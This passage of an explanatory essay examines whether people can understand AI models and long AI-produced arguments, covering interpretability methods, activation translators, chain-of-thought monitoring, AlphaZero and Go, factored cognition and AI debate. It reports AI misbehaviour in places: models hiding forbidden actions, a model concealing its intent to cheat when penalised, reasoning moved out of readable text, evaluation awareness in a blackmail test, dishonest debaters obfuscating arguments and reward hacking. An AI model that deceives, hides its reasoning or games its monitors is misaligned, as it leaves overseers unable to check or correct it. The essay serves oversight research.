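It would also help to ask where the proof fails for a function that has zeros away from the line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed such a function, which resembles the zeta function and has the same kind of symmetry about the line. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't work for this function, so anyone who understands the proof should be able to say which step breaks down. The outline suggests starting with the step that limits a sum over primes. Davenport and Heilbronn's function has no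 similar sum because, unlike the zeta function, it can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime. To say exactly what happens to the determinant and the chain of theta lifts, a person would have to know what each of them does in the proof.

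## Can people understand how AI models work and what they have learned?

The Riemann proof is at least an argument, so a reader can hope to find a reason for every step. The AI model that wrote it is a huge collection of stored numbers. A training program adjusted these numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs improved, and nobody chose any of them for a reason. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to explain how such models produce their outputs.

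People may want to know how a model calculates, or only what it has learned. A chess player can learn a new idea from a program without knowing how the program works.

### Stepping through a model

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described a strict standard called simulatability. A model meets it if a person, given an input and the model's stored numbers, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that no type of model passes automatically, because a very long list of simple rules can be harder to step through than a very small neural network.

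In 2019 Isaac Lage and colleagues tested how well people could use such rules as the rules got longer. They gave people sets of rules for making recommendations about imaginary aliens, such as what an alien should eat. People had to work out the recommendation, check one the experimenters supplied, or decide whether a change in the facts would alter it. Longer rules slowed people down but had less effect on their accuracy. Rules that introduced new intermediate concepts slowed people more than rules that repeated the same terms.

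When these studies were done, a person could often step through a model by hand. Producing one word from a large language model that way would now take a person tens of thousands of years. Simulatability is also a poor test of understanding, because Searle's man could pass it by following instructions he didn't understand. Lage's question about what would change is a better test, and people can sometimes answer it without doing the whole calculation.

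### Tracing a single answer

Researchers now let a computer do the calculation and then look for a much smaller set of steps that accounts for the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. A model's neurons, its basic calculating units, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They worked out what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it. For example, one group of features responds to Texas.

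For a given prompt, a computer draws a graph in which each dot is an active feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature affects another. It removes the dots and arrows that matter least, and the researchers then group related features by hand. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour that answer. A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

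The researchers tested the graph by interfering with the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who understands the graph could have predicted this, so by the ability test they understand something about how the model reached its answer.

But the graph leaves a lot out. The substitute doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, and making up for its errors takes a correction that nobody can interpret. Such errors can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting an older kind of substitute at just one layer usually made them as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

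Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person could usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, but needed more time to check it. In a summary of the work, Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. If each graph takes an hour and a half and explains one token, explaining a 5,000-token answer would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Many tokens need no explanation, and AI systems may be able to read the graphs for people, but someone would still have to put the results together.

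A larger working memory would clearly help here. Lindsey and colleagues think that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully, and they spent much of their effort simplifying graphs so that a person could understand them. Many of the features are uninteresting, such as the many in an addition problem that indicate only that the text is about numbers. A person with a larger memory could keep all of these in view and still notice the few that determine the answer. But the extra memory would not help her understand the parts of the calculation that the substitute misses.

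### Putting a model's activity into words

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. For years it had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving workable, and Anthropic already uses these translations to monitor its models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, which it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

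These decisions are evidence that a complete account takes a lot of work. They are weaker evidence that one is impossible, because both teams also had urgent problems to work on. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide that they had done things they weren't allowed to do, and Anthropic wanted to know why.

The translators are themselves language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take in another model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, and answer questions about them in plain language. To train them, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training a pair of models. The first turns a list of numbers into a few short paragraphs,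 and the second reconstructs the numbers from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close, so the text must contain much of the original information. The trained pairs recover roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers.

The translations have helped people explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case the translations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This explanation fits into two sentences, and the researchers found it without following the model's arithmetic.

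The researchers could also change a model's behaviour by editing a translation. They took one from the middle of a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", and converted the difference back into numbers. When they added these numbers to the model's activity, it dropped the "rabbit" rhyme about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the translation had captured some, but not all, of what affected the model's next words.

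### Are the translations true?

The training doesn't require the paragraphs to be true. Suppose the first model always wrote "a medieval king" for a passage about a modern president. The second model could learn what this meant, and the pair would score perfectly while misleading human readers.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports something like this in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Before the main training, the first model, the translator, normally learns from examples in which Claude guesses what another model might be thinking about a passage. In one version of the experiment, Claude had to write falsehoods instead. After training, 99.3 per cent of the resulting translator's claims were implausible, yet the pair recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the numbers, compared with 70 per cent for a pair trained normally. Only 21 per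 cent of the normal translator's claims were plausible when the main training began, and only 7.6 per cent when it ended.

One likely reason is that even the false translations usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which matters a great deal for the reconstruction. A pair trained only on the paragraph about the last word did nearly as well as the normal pair. Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than these. About 64 per cent of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of its claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24 per cent of its claims about details.

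*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four translators that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. The original passages contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims in each translator's output. For example, one passage gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the translation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet when another AI model saw only a translation and had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates, it was right at least 96 per cent of the time. A reader of the Jonn Hart translation would correctly learn that the passage concerned somebody's real name, but all the names given were wrong.

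These tests compare the translation with the passage because nobody has an independent record of what the model was representing. A claim that the passage doesn't support could still be true of the model. This doesn't excuse the three invented names, but it means the true error rate for claims about a model's reasoning is unknown and could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

A translation may also describe the wrong model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds explanations that draw on the translator's own processing instead of that of the model it was supposed to translate. When two kinds of translator described the same activity, their answers shared only a minority of concepts. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a plausible explanation offers little reassurance. Their title refers to a study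 in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. Similarly, several older methods of interpreting AI models produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their numbers are random.

People can guard against some of these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it keeps appearing at neighbouring words. They also check claims with other methods. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a graph of features confirmed this.

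Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, propose a translator that first tries to recover the original passage, so that people can inspect the recovered text before a separate model answers questions about it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) trained models to keep a word secret and tested whether translators could find it. The translators were most accurate, and their confidence was most informative, when they scored a list of possible answers prepared beforehand. This is useful for investigators who can list good candidates, but it helps less with a concept nobody has thought of.

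### Do translations replace memory and speed?

Someone who could memorise the thousands of numbers behind a translation would still have no idea what they meant. The translator must therefore be interpreting the numbers as well as saving people a lot of reading, and somebody has to check that interpretation.

Most translations also describe what a model represents at one moment without explaining how it got there. A translation might mention Texas in the middle of the Dallas prompt, but the reader would still have to find out whether the model used Texas to reach Austin or merely represented it. One way to find out is to edit the translation and see whether the answer changes. A person can come to understand a step of the calculation this way, but someone who only reads a list of themes is relying on a description and may be wrong about the model.

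The Russian replies show how translations can lead to understanding. The researchers formed a guess about the cause from the translation, then found support for it in the training data. If the cause had been an intricate interaction among thousands of features, the translation might have mentioned Russian just as often without helping them understand it.

### Reading what models write

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can store intermediate results in this text, called a chain of thought, and return to them later, much as a person does on paper. The chain of thought is also by far the easiest part of a model's reasoning to read, as long as it stays readable and contains the reasoning that matters.

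Studies from 2025 gave reasons to doubt both. Researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A team at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave out the intention and went on cheating.

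Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in the same year and found that training on results alone often makes the written reasoning hard for both people and other AI models to follow. Claude models were an exception. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions, though the final answers stayed clear. When Jose made a model continue from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But when the same model tried the same question several times, its more legible attempts were about as accurate as its less legible ones, which suggests that the reasoning didn't need to be illegible to work.

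By late 2026 a bigger concern was that models needed to write out less of their reasoning, which left people less to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without writing. That offers some protection, but it covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without writing.

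Translations of internal activity can partly make up for this. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers can't directly check what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked when such translations appeared. Translations that described the situation as a test were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic.

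### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People can also learn something from a program that gives no explanations. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside it for chess concepts that people might not have.

They used the fact that AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play. For a given position, they compared its internal activity along the line it preferred with its activity along a worse line it had rejected. They then searched for patterns that were consistently stronger along the preferred lines. Each pattern was a candidate concept, and the positions where it was strongest served as examples.

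Most of the candidates were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't yet choose the right moves in these positions, and trained it on some of the examples. They kept a concept only if that version then did better on new examples of it. They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared the patterns with AlphaZero's activity on positions from human games and from its own games, and discarded those that the human games could account for just as well.

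Four of the world's best grandmasters first tried to solve a set of chess positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging, because the grandmasters applied what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen. But there were only four of them, and without a comparison group we can't rule out that they had just got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The filter also makes the result hard to generalise. It kept concepts that a pupil could learn from a handful of examples, so it would have removed any that take a person years to learn or that no person could learn. The experiment therefore makes it likely that AlphaZero had some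 concepts that people lacked and could acquire, but it is little evidence about the rest of what AlphaZero has learned.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The game of Go provides evidence from far more people over a longer time. AlphaGo, an earlier program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and within a couple of years anyone could run programs of similar strength at home. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but rose markedly once superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than the new moves players had tried before.

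Some of this improvement must come from memory. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most early in the game, when similar positions recur and a player can memorise the program's replies without understanding why they work. But a professional who remembers a strange opening move still has to handle the positions that follow, and opponents soon leave the lines that both players have memorised.

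The players had roughly the same brains in 2021 as in 2015. They had better examples to study and programs they could use at any time to evaluate moves, so before 2016 they must have been missing ideas they were capable of learning. This fits Deutsch's view that people mainly lack knowledge. But professionals still lose to the programs, even after years of study. Perhaps further ideas would close the gap, or much of it comes from the programs searching through more positions than a person has time for.

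### Learnable concepts or no short description?

Language models may mostly use concepts that people already have or could learn. If so, people may eventually understand them one mechanism at a time, much as biologists understand a cell. Alternatively, the models may work so well because they combine an enormous number of small regularities with no pattern behind them. In that case, the only accurate description of a model would be about as long as the model itself.

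The first hypothesis got a good deal of support in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that individual neurons make much more sense than researchers had believed. A neuron can respond strongly in a positive or a negative direction. From preliminary audits of one language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these directions have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain mysterious. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found less than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable. Some neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures make sense once their history is known. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself". Without that history, the combination of "iy" and "do it yourself" would have been baffling.

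In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at the company Goodfire, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents experimented on neurons in a version of the model Qwen and described each one in words. A separate AI model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. It could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Writing such text is a demanding test, because a vague or wrong description would give the model little idea of what to write.

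The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, since the comparison was with random text. It's easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe than from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons' responses to each input and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That leaves far less to explain, but, as Bushnaq warned, a small rise in this error can undo a surprising amount of training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

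A model may have no short description even if each of its parts does. Giving each of the 30 million features in the Haiku study a ten-word label would produce 300 million words, which would take about ten years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. The labels would also leave out how the features affect one another. There are 450 trillion pairs of features, and although most of them probably don't matter, a person would need some way of knowing which do. So the two hypotheses are compatible, because people might be able to learn any particular concept in a model without being able to learn them all.

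A mind with enough memory and speed would overcome this difficulty. For the rest of us, it matters whether the features follow general rules. The rule "find the state, then find its capital" is very short and covers fifty states. No theory could shorten the list of capitals, but a person can keep the list on paper and understand how the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the rule extends beyond American states. When they put in features for other places, the model could still name the matching capital, though they sometimes had to activate those features more strongly, which suggests that such places fit the mechanism less naturally.

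The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is an exception to the rule. Someone can learn the rule and a few exceptions like this, but if nearly every city has its own shortcut, the rule explains much less of what the model does, and the accurate description gets longer with every city. Researchers could find out how common these shortcuts are by tracing the same question for several hundred cities and counting how often the answer changes when they suppress the state.

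## Can people judge a long argument by checking it in parts?

If an AI model's reasoning is too long for one person to follow, several people could split up the checking, or one person could check only the parts that matter most. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but most arguments about medicine, software or politics are in ordinary language, and somebody has to judge them. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct. The methods researchers have tried so far are better at helping people reach correct verdicts than at giving them that understanding.

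### Ten minutes each

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult mental work by splitting it into pieces, each small enough for one person to do without knowing about the rest. To judge a long report on a new medicine, for example, one person might check whether the conclusion follows from five findings, and five others might each check whether one finding follows from the data. Anyone whose piece is too big splits it again. If each piece is split into five, six rounds produce 15,625 pieces.

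*Factored Cognition*, a project page of the non-profit research organisation Ought, lists an experiment in which programmers tried something similar on mathematical puzzles. It was already under way in 2018. In a relay, the first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle and write notes for the second, who had ten minutes with those notes, and so on with a new player each time until someone solved it.

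One puzzle of this kind is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. For example, the digits of 41,063,625 (345³) can be rearranged to form two other cubes, 56,623,104 (384³) and 66,430,125 (405³). A player who thinks of sorting each cube's digits can pass on nearly everything that matters in one sentence. All three of these cubes become 01234566 when sorted, so a program only has to look for five cubes with the same sorted digits.

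Players didn't always receive such good notes. One participant could follow some puzzles quickly, but for others they got a ten-page document about everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes described a task that required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

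Ought (2018) described its early experiments, including the relay, as exploratory and not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Ten minutes is also a very tight limit. But the relay illustrates a difficulty with dividing work this way. Someone has to see enough of a problem to know where to split it. The experimenters did this when they divided picture puzzles for people who couldn't solve them whole.

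Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces after someone else had split it. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. People who hadn't read the review then judged one step each, and the claim counted as false if they found any step weak.

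People did no better than chance without an argument to look at. When they had one, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones under the settings that worked best in hindsight. Under another reasonable setting, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. So the judges' answers contained some information, but the judges disagreed so much that the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers.

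One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations from the review seemed to support this because they called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, and no short quotation could show it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a task helps only if people find the pieces easier to judge than the whole. Here the quotations made the claim harder to judge, since anyone who read the full review could have answered correctly.

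### One disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems choose the few parts of an argument that a human judge looks at. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every possible holiday. The proposal relies on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

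An example from the same paper shows how one step can settle a long argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024, when there are really 172. Someone checking this alone would have to test 1,024 numbers. In the debate, Alice has to say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 and 76, and the judge checks that these add up to 173. Bob replies that the second figure is wrong. Alice then has to split the upper half, from 513 to 1,024, and says 38 and 38. Bob again objects to the second figure, because the last quarter contains only 37 primes.

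Alice can choose which half to put her mistake in, but she can't get rid of it. After ten splits only one number is left, say 1,003. Alice has to claim it is prime, and Bob points out that it is 17 × 59. The judge has done ten additions and one multiplication. For the numbers up to a trillion, about forty splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues also prove a more general result about a judge who has time only for calculations whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system can supply an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if the computer needed exponentially many steps.

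The game of Go helps show why this works. Nobody could examine every way a game might continue from a given position. But if two perfect players play a single game from there, a beginner who knows the rules can count the final score and see which side was winning in the original position. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of places where the judge has to look in a debate need only grow logarithmically with the question's length.

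These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake about the last step. Even then, the judge gets proof only when Bob finds a mistake. If Bob shows that 1,003 isn't prime, Alice's total is certainly wrong, but if Alice says 172 and Bob can't find a mistake, the judge has to assume that he would have found one if it existed.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare AI models on mathematics that may be too hard for people to grade. They ask people to rule only on narrow objections, such as whether an example refutes a lemma. They acknowledge that, although an upheld objection proves an answer wrong, an answer with no upheld objections has only withstood the critics who examined it.

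### When neither side can find the mistake

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew the right count for every range. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to challenge at each of the ten splits, and he would have found the mistake in about one debate in 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can quickly show that such a number has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges,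 the claim will be true for nearly every small range the judge checks.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They had more trouble when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater would assert a relevant subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong, then repeat the process. After ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a false step, but even the debater who made it doesn't know which step is false.

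Honest arguments can look much the same. One had around thirty steps when less than half of it was written down. If mistakes are independent and each of thirty steps is 99 per cent likely to be right, there is a 74 per cent chance that they are all right. At 96 per cent per step, the chance is only 29 per cent. A judge would have to tell 99 per cent from 96 per cent at each step, and few people can do that by intuition.

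Part of the problem is that experts often know something for reasons a lay judge can't follow. They may have a concept that makes the argument short, or long experience of when an idea works. Without these, the argument can become enormously longer, as theorems do when mathematicians expand every definition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI system's own version of an argument may be quite short, while the version people could judge is too long for the system to write out.

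Debate was supposed to let people judge a long argument by exploring only a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano now think people can trust the result only if the debaters could find a mistake with the computing power they have, or if the argument would still hold despite a few mistakes. A judge with enough memory and speed could avoid this problem by checking every step.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

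*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the honest side doesn't need to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks one of these estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. The human judge decides only the last and smallest question. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of an error, with more points for a larger error, and loses points if it is wrong.

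Suppose the prover gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which one. The estimator assigns each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover challenges one of these estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can still classify the whole argument as wrong, because it expects one of the ten subclaims to be false.

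Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to any dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. They need two assumptions to show that an honest prover can also win. The prover must know whether its own subclaims are true, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly.

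Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. If each supporting study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that these errors overturn the majority is at most 4 per cent, even if the errors aren't independent. By contrast, an argument with a hundred steps that all have to be right will always fail if each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together.

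When a prover has only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, the method rejects them. This is sensible if accepting a false argument is dangerous, but it would also reject many sound arguments, including a lot of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking programs. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, so they had to repair their reasoning.

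The theorem is about which behaviour the rules reward on average, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about any particular question. It also doesn't show that real training would produce AI systems that play so well.

### Training models to write for a hurried reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the argument itself easier to check. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems, and gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible.

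The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the large model to play two roles, one writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and the other writing incorrect solutions that it would mistake for correct ones. They repeated this over several rounds, so that the verifier learned from the misleading solutions of earlier rounds.

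By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved many more problems than it had at the start. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In a pilot study with some design flaws, people also became worse at spotting mistakes in the deceptive solutions.

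Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, which is encouraging because nobody had told the model how to write for people. But the judges could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with more time. The experiment therefore shows that better writing can save a reader time, but not whether it would help with an argument that depends on concepts the reader doesn't have.

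A solution can also be easy to check without showing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues treat these as separate properties, and suggest that a model could reason in one text and write a proof for readers in another.

### How well do people judge with help?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known science and technology, each arguing for one of two answers. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change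 that could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy isn't much better than the 50 per cent people would get by guessing. The group with a single adviser also started out more accurate, which makes the two changes harder to compare. The best results came from combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident votes, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy any further.

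When AI models were the judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but didn't reliably help most of the others. Debate may still be useful in training. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained through debate were less likely to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, although another group of researchers had found that such exploitation got worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two other kinds of help on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least sure of its answer. In one test, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, hardly better than the model's own 37.7. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not clearly improve on questions that the model got wrong.

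In the other test, the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, but made no difference on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively, an omission people can't make up for by answering every smaller question correctly.

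Help works better when people already know what to look for. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a study of reviewers who check court cases against a list of legal requirements, such as proof that somebody agreed to a debt. An assistant that pointed to the relevant passages made the reviewers 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34 per cent faster. They didn't have to work out how to divide up each case, because the legal requirements already divided it into parts.

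AI systems can also look for mistakes before a person sees the argument. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems whose AI critic caught wrong solutions to almost all of them. But the critic accepted one solution that relied on a claim the cited references didn't prove, and repeatedly rejected another that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On one problem, a critic that had seen earlier attempts accepted seven incomplete versions, while a fresh critic rejected them all. Someone who has followed an argument from the beginning may understand it better, but can also become less alert to its gaps.

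### A verdict, a reason or the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a debate about a long piece of new software. One AI system says that a function returns the wrong value. The other defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A human judge can look that up in a minute and decide who is right. If the code is faulty, the judge reaches the correct verdict and knows a reason for it. But the judge may not know what most of the software does, or what changing another function would do.

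If the code is sound, the judge knows even less. The judge learns only that the library is the right version and that a competent critic found no stronger objection. This may be an excellent reason to trust the software, but it depends on the critic and doesn't explain why the code works. Similarly, in the debate about primes, the judge sees counts for only 21 of the 2,047 ranges that a complete check would involve.

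When a question is split among people, the person who judges the top step sees how the main subclaims support the conclusion, much like someone who knows the outline of the four colour proof. But the people who check the details may not know what those details are for. For example, a relay player can write a fast test for primes without knowing what puzzle it will help solve. So the team may reach a correct answer without anyone on it understanding the whole argument.

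Solutions written to be checked are the most promising of these methods for understanding, because the judge reads the entire argument, but they are also the most limited by length. A good debate can replace a lot of memory and speed when the judge needs only a verdict, but a person who wants to understand the whole argument still has to learn how its parts fit together.

Carro and colleagues did one experiment that comes close to testing this. People read a debate between AI systems on one question, then answered a different question about the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the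 benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions, but the result wasn't reliably better than guessing. Even a clear improvement might have come just from learning that supersonic airliners had existed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar oversight methods in production. It proposes audits of whether people understand the research that AI systems do for them. An auditor could change one part of a long argument and ask the people who approved it what else would have to change. A team might pass such an audit by having each member answer questions about one part, even if no member could pass alone.
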